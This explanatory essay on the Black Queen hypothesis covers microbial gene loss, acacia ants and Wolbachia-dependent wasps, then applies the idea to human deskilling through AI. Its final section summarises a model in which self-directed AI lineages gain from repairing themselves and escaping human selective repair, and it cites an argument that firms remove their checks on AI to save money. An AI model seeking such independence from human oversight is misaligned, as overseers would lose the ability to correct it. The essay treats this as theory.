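Auxotrophs also appeared in three of the eight populations that received no amino acids, where they made up 1 or 2 per cent of the cells. These auxotrophs could not grow alone without added amino acids. With a self-sufficient strain from the same population, they did as well as they did alone with amino acids added, so they must have been getting amino acids from their neighbours.

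The auxotrophs from the populations with added amino acids could live this way too. They grew better with self-sufficient strains from their own population than with the ancestor. Either the auxotrophs had become better at obtaining amino acids from other cells or their neighbours had started to release more. The auxotrophs may also have taken amino acids directly from other cells instead of relying on leakage. D'Souza and Kost mention work in which starving *E. coli* auxotrophs built tiny tubes to other cells and drew amino acids through them.

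Auxotrophs spread in the 2016 experiment even without added amino acids, although Ramesh and colleagues found that their *E. coli* leaked too little for such a loss to be an advantage. The effect of rarity helps reconcile the two results. In the 2016 experiment, auxotrophs from the unsupplemented populations also did worse than the ancestor when both started in equal numbers. They did better than self-sufficient cells only when they were rare, for example when they started at 1 to 100, because a small amount of amino acids can support a few auxotrophs but not many. It is also uncertain whether selection favoured the original mutation in these populations. When the researchers put one such mutation into the ancestor, it brought no measurable advantage, even with amino acids in the medium.

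In the populations with added amino acids, whichever type started out rare also increased, as negative frequency dependence predicts. This could happen even though the medium fed everyone, because each day's supply was limited. Auxotrophs started growing sooner than the others and also stopped sooner, probably because they had used up the added amino acids. They then had to rely on what their self-sufficient neighbours produced, which kept growing for longer, probably until the sugar ran low.

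A larger outside supply of a shared resource can eliminate the organisms that produce it. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* reproduces an earlier experiment with yeast, some of which made an enzyme that splits table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Yeast that did not make the enzyme could also use these sugars, so both types could coexist. When experimenters added glucose, one of the simpler sugars, the non-producers relied less on the producers, which declined and eventually died out. The remaining yeast grew well while the glucose lasted, but there were no producers left to supply sugar if it ran out.

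### Which partner becomes dependent

In the amino acid experiment, helpers and beneficiaries descended from the same ancestor and competed for the same sugar. When two species use different foods, either could end up as the helper, so another question is which one will.

Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function*, examined this with two strains of *E. coli* that stood in for two species. The strains were genetically identical except that one could live only on the sugar mannose and the other only on galactose. Both carried a plasmid with a gene for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin. Destroying ampicillin is leaky because it also lowers the concentration around neighbouring cells. *Species interactions drive the spread of ampicillin resistance in human-associated gut microbiota* shows this in a separate experiment,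 in which ampicillin harmed sensitive *E. coli* much less when resistant *E. coli* shared the liquid.

The researchers grew 18 mixed populations of the mannose and galactose strains in ampicillin for 500 generations. Sensitive cells of both strains soon appeared and multiplied. In 15 of the populations, the galactose strain then lost its resistance entirely and relied on the mannose strain for protection. The reverse never happened. If both strains had been equally likely to lose their resistance, the probability of all 15 populations turning out the same way would have been 1 in 16,384.

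Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each strain would lose without the resistance gene. Even without the plasmid, the galactose strain tolerated ampicillin better than the mannose strain did, so the mannose strain benefited more from keeping the gene. A difference in fitness burden cannot explain the pattern, because resistance reduced both strains' fitness equally when there was no ampicillin. The pattern also does not depend on which strain removed the antibiotic more efficiently.

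An invented example shows how this difference can decide the outcome. Suppose that keeping the gene slows each strain's growth by 4 per cent. At first, nearly every cell is resistant and ampicillin disappears quickly, so it slows sensitive galactose cells by only 1 per cent and sensitive mannose cells by 2 per cent. Losing the gene is therefore an advantage in both strains. As sensitive cells become more common, the community destroys less ampicillin, and the harm rises to 2 per cent for galactose cells and 4 per cent for mannose cells. Mannose cells no longer benefit from losing the gene, but sensitive galactose cells still gain 2 per cent and keep replacing the resistant ones. As resistant galactose cells disappear, more ampicillin stays in the water, which makes resistance an advantage for mannose cells. Resistant mannose cells therefore increase and destroy the extra ampicillin, and this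 continues until the galactose strain has no resistant cells left.

Economists call this comparative advantage. Who does a job depends on what each party would give up by doing it, so the party that is best at the job may not end up doing it. The result also fits a prediction of the original hypothesis. Because the mannose strain supplied the protection and did not compete for galactose, sensitive galactose cells could drive their resistant relatives to extinction.

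This also shows that the beneficiary is not always the weaker partner. The galactose strain, which became dependent, could cope better without the gene than the mannose strain, which remained the helper because losing the gene would have harmed it too much. The galactose strain still gave up part of its outside option, since keeping the gene would have made it safer if the mannose strain had disappeared. But it would have coped better alone than the mannose strain would have without the gene.

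Hesse and O'Brien point out that a species with a larger population or a higher mutation rate could also have a better chance of becoming the beneficiary, because it is likely to produce a loss-of-function mutation sooner. The two strains in this experiment were too similar in other respects to show how much such differences matter among wild species.

Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues also present a model in which communities that need several leaky functions could arrive at an "equitable and efficient division of labor". Their experiment had only one function to divide, and one strain ended up providing it. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory* gives a reason to doubt that the division will always be fair. It simulated *E. coli* strains that leaked two amino acids, for 189 pairs of amino acids. For 139 of those pairs, two arrangements were each stable over some range of leakiness, meaning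 that neither strain could grow faster by changing on its own. Either each strain made one amino acid and got the other from its partner, or one strain made both and the other made neither.

### More distant partners and larger communities

Hesse and O'Brien wrote in 2024 that experiments on Black Queen evolution were rare and had mainly used closely related strains. The amino acid study used descendants of one ancestor, the antibiotic study used two versions of one bacterium, and both grew the cells in simple media. In nature, the supply of a leaky product varies from place to place and over time, and a cell may share it with hundreds of species as well as with its own relatives. Hesse and O'Brien also note that rich surroundings may make a lost nutrient easier to replace, but may also reduce the burden of the function so much that losing it brings little benefit.

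*Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant* reports experiments on two unrelated bacteria. *Rhodopseudomonas palustris* fixes nitrogen and releases some of it as ammonium. *Vibrio natriegens* can also fix nitrogen, but the researchers disabled this ability in some of its cells by deleting a gene that switches it on. The mutants could then live on the ammonium from *R. palustris*. Yet when the researchers supplied ammonium to *V. natriegens* directly, the mutants grew only about as well as their ancestor. This may be because bacteria commonly switch off nitrogen fixation when ammonium is plentiful, so a mutant has little left to save. The paper calls such a mutant a beneficiary only if the loss improves its growth. This case shows that losing a function can save a cell little energy even when performing that function takes a lot.

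Larger communities are harder to follow. The dependence found in the Baltic Sea cultures of Pacheco-Valenciana and colleagues may have existed long before, and the cultures did not show how it arose. Simulations give some idea of what to expect. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of how such exchanges evolve, describes a model that began with cells able to make three essential shared products. Cells then lost functions at random, and all seven possible kinds of loss appeared, from the loss of a single function to the loss of all three.

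There are also signs of similar evolution outside the laboratory. D'Souza and Kost point to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. The mucus there is rich in amino acids, and researchers have isolated both auxotrophs and self-sufficient strains from it. D'Souza and Kost also suggest that selection may have caused some of the gene losses in bacteria that live inside insects. Biologists often attribute these losses to genetic drift. About 1,000 of these bacteria pass from one insect to the next, roughly as many cells as D'Souza and Kost transferred each day in their experiment. Selection could therefore explain some of the losses, but they acknowledge that this requires conditions inside an insect's cells to be as rich as the laboratory medium.

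### Whether the loss can be undone

A beneficiary would be much safer if it could regain the lost ability when the supply failed. How easily it can do so depends first on what happened to the gene.

D'Souza and Kost read the genomes of eight auxotrophs and found both small mutations and large deletions. Two strains from the medium without amino acids had a single-letter DNA change in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the machinery that copies DNA into RNA. In another strain, a mutation had placed a stop signal in the middle of a regulatory gene. One further mutation could in principle reverse either of these changes. Two other strains had each lost a stretch of about 13,000 letters, which no small mutation could restore. In one of them, the missing stretch contained 20 genes, including two that the cell needs to make the amino acid proline.

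In *Recurrent Reverse Evolution Maintains Polymorphism After Strong Bottlenecks in Commensal Gut Bacteria*, Sousa, Ramiro and colleagues (2017) followed *E. coli* in the gut and found that mutations repeatedly reversed earlier evolutionary changes, which kept more than one type of cell in the population.

The losses that save the most tend to be the hardest to reverse. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways a cell can stop making a shared product. If a mutation makes the protein useless but the cell keeps producing it, the cell saves nothing. If the mutation switches the gene off, the cell saves the resources needed to make the protein and still has the gene. Deleting the gene also saves the resources needed to carry and copy it. A disabled gene may soon be lost too, because damaged genes can produce toxic protein fragments,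 and selection then removes them quickly. A recent loss may therefore be reversible when an older one is not.

Timing also makes it hard to regain a lost function. While the supply lasts, a cell that regains the function gains nothing from it and may grow more slowly. Once the supply stops, an auxotroph can barely divide, so it has little opportunity to produce the mutation it needs. Recovery would then depend on a relative having already regained the ability by chance. In the amino acid experiment, the population was much safer than its auxotrophs because at least 80 per cent of the cells were still self-sufficient and would have carried on if the added amino acids had stopped. The galactose strain had no such reserve in the 15 populations where all its cells had become sensitive.

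Mutation cannot rebuild a deleted gene, but a bacterium can regain one in a single step from another bacterium through horizontal gene transfer. This works only if some neighbour still has the gene and the recipient benefits from keeping it. No known strain of *Prochlorococcus* has taken up *katG* again, perhaps because it would not benefit from keeping the gene.

Cells can also evolve ways to compensate for a missing gene. In *A cheater founds the winning lineages*, Widney, Phillips and colleagues (2025) started with *E. coli* that lacked an enzyme needed to make the active form of vitamin B6. The bacteria evolved a new pathway to the vitamin from side reactions that other enzymes already carried out at a low level. The most successful lineages descended from a cheater, as the title indicates. The effects of losing the enzyme were therefore not permanent, although the experiment does not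 show that every missing pathway has a substitute.

An organism may remain dependent even after it regains a lost gene. *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* examined yeast that could not make the amino acid arginine and got it from *E. coli*, in a partnership that also involved the exchange of histidine. After the two had evolved together, the researchers restored the yeast's ability to make arginine. The evolved yeast still grew better with the bacteria than alone, while yeast from before the experiment, given the same ability, did not. The evolved yeast had also become worse at using ammonium as a source of nitrogen and had come to rely on arginine for nitrogen too. Other parts of the yeast's metabolism had adapted to the supply of arginine, and restoring one gene did not undo those changes.

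Gene transfer can also create dependence when the new gene lets a bacterium live on its neighbours' waste. Hesse and O'Brien expect this kind of dependence to cause less conflict than dependence through gene loss, because the bacterium now uses a different food and competes less with its supplier. If the waste is toxic, removing it may also benefit the species that produced it.

### When a lost function makes room for a new one

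Takeuchi and colleagues show in a computer model that Black Queen evolution, usually seen as a steady loss of functions, can also help new ones evolve. A gene that changes its function normally has to pass through versions that do nothing useful, and these kill the cell if it needs the original function. The standard solution is gene duplication, in which one copy keeps the original function while the other is free to change. In a Black Queen community, neighbouring cells can supply the original function instead.

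The model represents each gene as four binary digits. The string 0000 makes an essential product, 1111 performs a new function that is useful but not essential, and the other 14 strings do nothing. Takeuchi and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In one, each cell kept the essential product to itself, so a gene could change safely only if the cell had a spare copy. In the other, cells shared the product with their neighbours. The researchers measured how long the new gene took to reach more than 99 per cent of the population, including the cells that still made the original product.

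When duplication was rare compared with deletion, the new gene spread several times faster in the version with sharing. When duplication was common, the gene took about as long to spread in both versions, because most cells could then use a spare copy anyway.

Carrying an unused gene slows growth slightly, which favors cells that delete it, but in the model this did little to prevent new functions from evolving from the old gene, because most non-producing lineages died out too soon for the difference in growth to matter. New non-producing lineages kept replacing older ones because they were more likely to have producers nearby. Lineages died out at an average age of about 3,000 generations, while selection needs roughly 10,000 generations to remove a gene that reduces growth by 1 part in 10,000.

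The effect depended on how much of a burden it was to make the shared product. A moderate burden helped the new gene spread, while a heavy one made it spread more slowly than it would have without any sharing. A cell whose old gene has evolved a new function no longer has a disabled copy that a mutation could repair, so to make the original product again, it would need to get a working copy of the gene from a neighbour.

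## Acacia ants and infected wasps: dependence caused by the supplier

The bacteria described so far became dependent without any push from their suppliers. *Alteromonas*, for instance, breaks down peroxide only to protect itself. But a supplier can also cause the dependence, either by disabling the other organism's ability or by harming it in a way that forces it to adapt. Biologists call this manipulation when the change benefits the organism that causes it, though the word does not imply a plan.

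### How acacia nectar blocks a digestive enzyme

*Pseudomyrmex* ants live on several species of acacia tree and drive off plant-eating animals. In return, the tree provides nectar, small solid food bodies and nesting space. The nectar comes from glands outside the flowers and plays no part in pollination. *Divergent investment strategies of Acacia myrmecophytes and the coexistence of mutualists* compares how much different acacia species provide.

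Ordinary nectar often contains sucrose, or table sugar. Before an animal can use sucrose, the enzyme invertase has to split it into two simpler sugars. In acacia nectar the sucrose is already gone. Heil, Rattke and Boland (2005), in *Postsecretory Hydrolysis of Nectar Sucrose and Specialization in Ant/Plant Mutualism*, traced this to a reaction that splits the sugar after the tree secretes it. National Geographic (2013) compares the nectar to lactose-free milk, in which the manufacturer has already broken down the sugar that some people cannot digest.

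Adult workers of these ants have no working invertase, so they cannot digest ordinary nectar. Martin Heil, who led the research, doubted the obvious explanation that the ants had lost the enzyme because the tree did the digesting for them, since the loss restricts their diet so severely. In 2008 he showed that the larvae do have working invertase, which meant that the ants had kept the gene and something was stopping the enzyme in adults.

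*Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2013) identifies the cause as chitinase, another enzyme and one of the main proteins in the nectar. A worker emerges from her pupa with working invertase. When she first eats acacia nectar as an adult, the chitinase in it blocks the invertase in her midgut. From then on she cannot digest sucrose, so she keeps feeding on the tree's nectar.

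The researchers showed in two ways that chitinase blocks invertase outside living ants. When they added chitinase to cell-free liquid from ant guts, the invertase quickly became less active. The same happened in gels that keep proteins in their working form. Chitinase could not have switched off the invertase gene without living cells, so it probably acts on the invertase itself.

Feeding tests also suggest that the nectar causes the dependence. Young workers that started adult life on sucrose syrup digested it without trouble, while workers that started on acacia nectar later refused sugar water. In principle, then, a worker could keep her invertase by eating something else first. According to Heil, as reported by ZME Science (2013), this almost never happens, either because the nectar is the nearest food or because older workers feed it to her.

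This loss therefore differs from a Black Queen loss, although the adult ant ends up just as dependent. The ant still makes invertase but then cannot use it, so there is no obvious saving. The species also loses nothing permanently. According to National Geographic, the blocking is irreversible in the individual worker, but each new generation starts with the enzyme intact. If the trees stopped producing chitinase, the next workers to emerge could digest sucrose.

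### Whether the ants are exploited or kept loyal

Ants and acacias do not inherit each other, so a young tree has to acquire its ants from elsewhere. A colony that found better food off the tree could keep nesting in it but neglect its defence. The blocked enzyme makes this less attractive. Because the workers get their energy from their own tree, damage to the tree reduces their food, and they benefit from defending it. *Drowning out the protection racket* (Denison, 2014) describes the same effect from the ants' side, with the diet reducing their ability to benefit from other hosts. In the terms used earlier, the tree has worsened the ants' outside option.

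The laboratory assays measured enzyme activity, so they cannot show whether the ants are worse off overall. The ants lose sucrose as a food source, but their tree provides a steady supply of sugar they can digest, along with shelter and solid food. A colony that would have fed almost entirely on its tree anyway might do no better with working invertase. A better test would be to give young workers sucrose first, return them to the tree, and see whether their colonies raise more or fewer offspring than ordinary ones.

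There is some evidence that trees have a reason to keep feeding their ants well. González-Teuber, Silva Bueno and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Host Investment in Extrafloral Nectar (EFN) Improves the Efficiency*, found that more nectar brought better defence, both against plant-eaters and against ants that use the tree without protecting it. A tree that gave its dependent ants less would probably get less protection. But *Divergent investment strategies* found that some acacia species provide much less nectar, food and nesting space than others, so the ants' dependence doesn't guarantee them a generous host.

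The blocked enzyme also protects the tree against only some kinds of abuse. In *How to Prevent Cheating*, Kautz, Lumbsch and colleagues (2009) examined ants that live on acacias without defending them. They asked whether these ants were cheaters, whose ancestors had defended trees, or parasites, whose ancestors never had. Using the ants' family tree, they found that the species they studied were all parasites. They concluded that the defending ants' specialised digestion can stop them from turning into cheaters but cannot keep parasites out. The absence of cheaters fits that conclusion, although it could have other causes.

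It is less certain that chitinase evolved in the nectar because of its effect on ants. Plants commonly make chitinases as a defence against fungi, so the enzyme may first have kept the nectar from spoiling and affected the ants only by accident. The food bodies show how such a match can arise. They contain substances that block many protein-digesting enzymes, but the ants rely mainly on one that still works. However, related plants make the same blocking substances, and many ants and spiders have the same enzyme. National Geographic's *Ant bodyguards get exclusive contract from trees* reports that the researchers suspect tree and ant suited each other from the start and then became more specialised. If the nectar has a similar history, the tree still causes the dependence and selection has maintained the manipulation, but the chitinase may have first evolved in the nectar for another reason.

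### A wasp that cannot make eggs without its bacteria

The acacia disables the enzyme but also provides food. It is much harder to say what the supplier provides to the wasp *Asobara tabida*.

The supplier is *Wolbachia*, a group of bacteria that live inside the cells of insects and other invertebrates. Only mothers pass them on, through the egg. Most infected insects can live and reproduce without *Wolbachia*. The bacteria often spread by interfering with reproduction in ways that increase the number of infected females. *A. tabida* is a small wasp whose young grow inside fruit-fly larvae.

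Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, tested 13 populations of the wasp and found *Wolbachia* in every individual. When they removed the bacteria with an antibiotic, the females produced no mature eggs but were normal in size, weight, activity and behaviour. Males without the bacteria were fertile.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that the antibiotic had damaged the ovaries directly or that the dying bacteria had released something poisonous. For instance, females of *Asobara citri*, a closely related species that does not carry *Wolbachia*, still made eggs after the same treatment.

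A second study strengthened the case. Each wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*, called wAtab1, wAtab2 and wAtab3. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004), in *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, used low doses of antibiotic that removed some strains and left others. About a fifth of females had no offspring under laboratory conditions even with all three strains, and losing wAtab1 or wAtab2 made no clear difference. But all eight females that had lost wAtab3 were sterile. Four of the eight belonged to later generations that had never received the antibiotic, so the drug itself could not have sterilised them.

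The researchers then bred four lines of wasps, each with a different combination of strains that included wAtab3. Females in all four lines had about 250 eggs on average. When they removed all the bacteria from 78 females of these lines, none had any eggs.

### How a host can adjust to a parasite until it needs it

The later work traces the sterility to programmed cell death, in which an animal's body kills its own cells in a controlled way. Eggs need some cell death in the ovaries to develop properly. Programmed cell death also defends against infection, because a microbe living inside a cell usually dies with the cell. Many such microbes therefore suppress it. *Programmed cell death in host-symbiont associations, viewed through the Gene Ontology* describes this for the parasites that cause malaria and Chagas' disease.

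Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, found that without *Wolbachia*, cells in the egg chambers of the wasp *A. tabida* die on a large scale and the eggs never mature. The review *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes how this dependence may have evolved. The wasp responded to infection with more cell death, and the bacteria suppressed it. Because egg development needs some cell death, the wasp then evolved a stronger signal for it to make up for the suppression.

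Suppose, using invented numbers, that eggs develop best when the cell-death signal has a strength of 10, and that the bacteria block half of whatever signal the wasp produces. A newly infected female gets a signal of 5 and lays 80 eggs, while her uninfected ancestors laid 100. A mutant that produces a signal of 20 gets 10 after the blocking and lays 100 eggs again, so the mutation spreads. If an antibiotic then removes the bacteria, the full signal of 20 reaches the egg chambers and a female with the mutation lays no eggs.

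Each step in this sequence benefits the wasp that takes it, because the bacteria are already there. Yet the wasps end up with the same 100 eggs they had before the infection, and they can no longer reproduce without the parasite. Going back would also be hard, because a female with the old, weaker signal would lay fewer eggs while infected, and a female that lost the bacteria but kept the strong signal would lay none. Aanen and Hoekstra (2007), in *The evolution of obligate mutualism*, attribute the wasp's dependence to this kind of adjustment to a parasite's harm.

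The 2004 study shows how the bacteria could have spread without doing the wasps any good. When a male carrying wAtab1 or wAtab2 mates with a female that lacks the strain, about 78 per cent of the fertilised eggs die. Fertilised wasp eggs become daughters and unfertilised ones become sons, so only the daughters are affected. Females that carried only wAtab3 averaged between 97 and 129 daughters with males of their own line, but only 12 to 16 with males that carried all three strains. A female that has the male's strains avoids this loss, so once infected males are common, infected females leave more daughters than uninfected ones and the infection spreads. Mothers pass on the three strains together, so wAtab3 could have spread along with the other two. It may also have caused the same kind of loss itself, but the researchers could not test this because females without wAtab3 lay no eggs.

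Differences among the wasps fit the idea that they adjusted to the bacteria to different degrees. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, note that females from a French population make no eggs after treatment, while females from a Canadian one make a few that die early. Earlier work had found that the wasp's own genes determine how severe the effect is. *A. tabida* is also the only species in its genus that depends on *Wolbachia* for eggs, so the dependence is probably recent.

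Kremer and colleagues also compared gene activity in infected and treated wasps. *Wolbachia* appeared to affect genes involved in cell death, immunity and the control of harmful forms of oxygen. Ovaries with and without eggs differ for many reasons, so in the French wasps the researchers examined only the part of the ovary that never contains eggs. Even so, a comparison of living wasps cannot show which changes came first in their evolution.

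### Other explanations for the wasp's dependence

Before the cell-death results, Dedeine and colleagues had described three ways the wasp might have come to need wAtab3. One was a more general form of the adjustment just described. Another was that an infected mother's eggs contain a bacterial poison, and only daughters that inherit wAtab3 have the antidote. This mechanism would require no change in the wasp's genes, so the wasp could still evolve resistance and get rid of the bacteria. If the wasp's genes had changed, the dependence would probably be permanent.

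The remaining explanation resembles the Black Queen hypothesis. If wAtab3 could perform some step in egg production, the wasp's own gene for that step would become redundant, and mutations could disable it without harm. Selection might even favour the loss if doing the job twice wasted resources. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, *Wolbachia* restores egg production in females with certain mutations in a gene that controls sexual development. The bacteria can therefore make up for a broken host gene, but this was a different strain in a different insect.

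The cell-death findings make the adjustment account more likely but don't rule out the others, since more than one process may have contributed. Dedeine and colleagues also allow that wAtab3 may at first have increased the number of eggs, as *Wolbachia* does in another parasitic wasp. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that *A. tabida* came to need its bacteria without ever having gained from them.

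### Needing a partner and gaining from it

Pannebakker and colleagues describe the wasp's history as a swift transition from parasitism to mutualism. That is accurate if mutualism only means that neither side can do without the other. The antibiotic experiments cannot establish mutualism in the sense that both sides do better than they would have if they had never met.

In the experiments, females had about 250 eggs with the bacteria and none without them. This difference measures need, or how badly the wasp would do if it lost its partner now. Measuring gain would require comparing the 250 eggs with the number the wasp's ancestors laid before they were infected. Those ancestors must have been able to make eggs, but nobody knows how many. Every wasp in the 13 populations carried *Wolbachia*, so there was no uninfected population to compare, and a female that has just lost her bacteria still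 has genes adjusted to them. A related wasp, *A. citri*, can manage without the bacteria, but its fertility may differ for other reasons.

An organism can greatly need a partner while gaining little from it, as *Prochlorococcus* probably did, or nothing, as in the invented example of the wasp. But bedbugs both need their *Wolbachia* and gain from it, because it makes B vitamins that are scarce in blood, their only food.

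An insect can also gain from *Wolbachia* without needing it. *From bad to good* (2007) describes a population of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in which biologists had watched *Wolbachia* spread as a parasite. When they returned about 20 years later, the bacteria had evolved to make their hosts more fertile. Killing the bacteria with an antibiotic would leave these flies with fewer eggs but still able to reproduce. That effect is much smaller than the one in *A. tabida*, even though the benefit to the flies is better established.

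*A. tabida* may get other benefits from its bacteria. Kremer and colleagues mention that *Wolbachia* protects some fruit flies against viruses, and it could protect the wasp too. *Wolbachia Associations with Insects* suggests that as hosts adapt to the bacteria, the manipulation weakens and the relationship may come to depend on such benefits. Biologists would have to demonstrate them separately, because removing the bacteria would stop egg production just as completely if there were no other benefits.

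The wasp is safer than its dependence alone would suggest, because *Wolbachia* reaches the next generation only through eggs. A strain that reduced the number of eggs would usually reduce its own numbers too. *Alteromonas* can cut back its help to *Prochlorococcus* without a similar loss. But what benefits the bacteria does not always benefit the wasp. Males do not pass the bacteria on, and wAtab1 and wAtab2 spread by killing the daughters of females that lack them.

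## From microbes to people: what the hypothesis says about AI

Humans already depend on other organisms for vitamin C, which their distant ancestors made for themselves. Most mammals still make it from glucose, but humans, apes and monkeys cannot, because they inherited a broken copy of the gene for the last enzyme in the process from a common ancestor that lived roughly 60 million years ago. They get the vitamin mainly from plants, which make it for their own use.

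Losing the ability to make vitamin C does almost no harm to an animal that eats fruit and leaves. So many foods contain the vitamin that a person can avoid most of them and stay healthy. The loss becomes dangerous when all of these foods run out at once, as they did on long sailing voyages. Sailors lived on dried and salted food that contained almost no vitamin C, and after one to three months they developed scurvy, which is fatal if untreated. Scurvy was a leading cause of death at sea for about three centuries.

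Biologists have not established whether selection or chance disabled the gene. Chance is the simpler explanation, because if the ancestor's diet already contained plenty of the vitamin, a broken gene made no difference and could spread through genetic drift. Selection is also possible, since making the vitamin uses glucose and the enzyme produces hydrogen peroxide as a by-product. But every living descendant of that ancestor has the broken gene, so researchers cannot compare descendants that lost the gene with descendants that kept it, as they did with *E. coli*. The human copy has since lost whole segments, so no single mutation could repair it.

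### How the terms carry over

Extending the Black Queen hypothesis to people who use AI is an analogy. The nearest published arguments draw on other parts of biology, such as the shrinking genomes of bacteria that live inside insects. The terms correspond roughly as follows:

| Term | *Prochlorococcus* | People who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Breaking down peroxide | A skill, such as translating contracts |
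| Cost of performing it | Iron and other materials for the enzyme | Training, regular practice and wages |
| Helper | *Alteromonas* and other microbes | The company that runs the AI, and people who still have the skill |
| Beneficiary | *Prochlorococcus* | A person or firm without the skill |
| Leakiness | High: neighbours share the cleaner water | Low for a paid AI service, high for some of what skilled people do |
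| Spread of the loss | Mutants outgrow their ancestors | People stop practising or learning, and cheaper competitors win the work |
| Outside option | Almost no chance of survival at the sunlit surface | Doing the work badly, or finding someone who still can |

The comparison of B, the saving, with C, the harm, applies easily to AI. Suppose a translation agency spends 8 per cent of its income on keeping its staff able to translate without AI. If it relied on AI alone, it would lose 3 per cent of its income because some clients would notice the difference, so it would gain overall by letting its staff lose the skill.

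In the ocean, C rises as helpers become rarer, which lets the helpers recover. The agency's loss of 3 per cent doesn't rise as translators become rarer, because the AI works as well for the thousandth agency as for the first. This resembles the case in which unrelated species supply the function and the mutant drives its ancestor to extinction. The loss of translators may still be limited if the AI makes mistakes that only a translator can find, because the remaining translators can charge more as they become scarce. But training a translator takes years, so their number would recover slowly.

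People who keep a skill resemble Black Queen helpers more closely than an AI company does. A translator who reports an error in a widely used AI system helps everyone who uses the system, whether or not they pay her. Users may therefore depend both on a company that charges them and can refuse them, and on a shrinking number of experts whose help reaches them for free.

Losing a skill does not by itself make someone worse off. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) describes a stage at which the machine gains information while the human loses the ability to deal with the environment, and calls this characteristic of parasitism. But *Prochlorococcus* also lost an ability, and probably gained slightly. Showing that AI is a parasite in the usual sense would require comparing how well off people are now with how well off they were before AI. They could have been better off then than they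 would be if they lost AI now, because they would no longer have the skills they had before.

### How people lose skills

People lose skills without any genetic change. A trained person can lose a skill within months of not using it, as researchers have measured in doctors. A student who relies on AI from the start may never learn the skill, and if most students do this, a profession could lose it in one generation.

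Institutions can also stop teaching a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The Academy could do this because people were still able to learn the skill, much as each new generation of acacia ants starts with a working enzyme. But an ant larva makes the enzyme without help, whereas a student needs a teacher or at least good instructions, so a skill is much harder to relearn if nobody has practised it for a generation.

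Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model of this difficulty. They took the idea from *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and whose genome has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to 580. Humans take the bacterium's place in the model. Their capability, H, runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here D is the proportion of work that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The first part describes learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves. ε, set at 0.01, is the small amount that a complete beginner can learn from. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate.

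In simulations, average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.16 when K was 0.90. Recovery was very slow because learning in the model depends on existing skill. With no delegation, someone at half capability learns about 25 times as fast as someone at zero.

That assumption is reasonable for a society that has run out of teachers, but much less so for one beginner with a good teacher. The threshold is also less certain than the exact figures suggest. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting in four fields from only one measured decline in each, which they acknowledge cannot test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics results from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but scores may have fallen for many other reasons. To place real systems on the scale, they divided AI test scores by those of human experts.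 This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, but the ratio does not measure how much work people would hand over.

In the case of AI, competition takes the place of natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical future in which firms first check what their AI systems produce, then remove the checks to save money after months or years without needed corrections. Companies and countries that refuse to delegate lose to those that delegate. The skill can disappear without any worker or firm wanting it to, because those that keep it charge more for the same work.

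Unlike bacteria, people can foresee that a supply may fail and keep a skill for that reason. When they compete with rivals who don't keep it, they are at a disadvantage. A law or professional rule that requires everyone to keep the skill removes that disadvantage, and microbial communities have no equivalent.

AI companies also differ from *Alteromonas* because they supply others on purpose. They sell access, so they gain when customers have no alternative, as an acacia gains when its ants cannot digest other sugar. They can close one customer's account while serving the rest, which makes the supply excludable. A model that people can download and run on their own machines is closer to a leaky supply, since the developer cannot easily take back the copies.

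### AI systems that depend on human repair

AI systems depend on people too. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether this dependence would lead natural selection to favour AI that benefits humans. In their model, humans are the helpers and AI systems are the beneficiaries.

The model follows lineages of AI systems, each a family of copies that share the same trained model and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy is either self-directed, using all its resources to make more copies, or what Lo and Zhao call aligned, spending a proportion c of its resources on a service to humans. Occasionally, with probability p per cycle, a failure hits the whole lineage at once. Humans then restore some of the copies. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how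 accurately humans direct their help.

Aligned copies multiply more slowly in normal times but are more likely to survive a failure. Helping humans therefore acts as insurance. If humans give no other rewards, the proportion of aligned behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake. The third subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself, hA, relative to the human ability to restore it, hH.

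In one example, failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and the service uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If humans never make mistakes and the AI cannot restore itself, selection favours aligned behaviour 20 per cent of the time. If humans are right 95 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 15 per cent. If the AI can also restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, it falls to about 4 per cent, and slightly more self-repair brings it to zero.

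In the model, humans therefore have influence only to the extent that they can withhold repair from copies that do not help them. If help reaches every copy, as the cleaned water reaches every *Prochlorococcus* cell, no lineage gains an advantage by being useful to humans.

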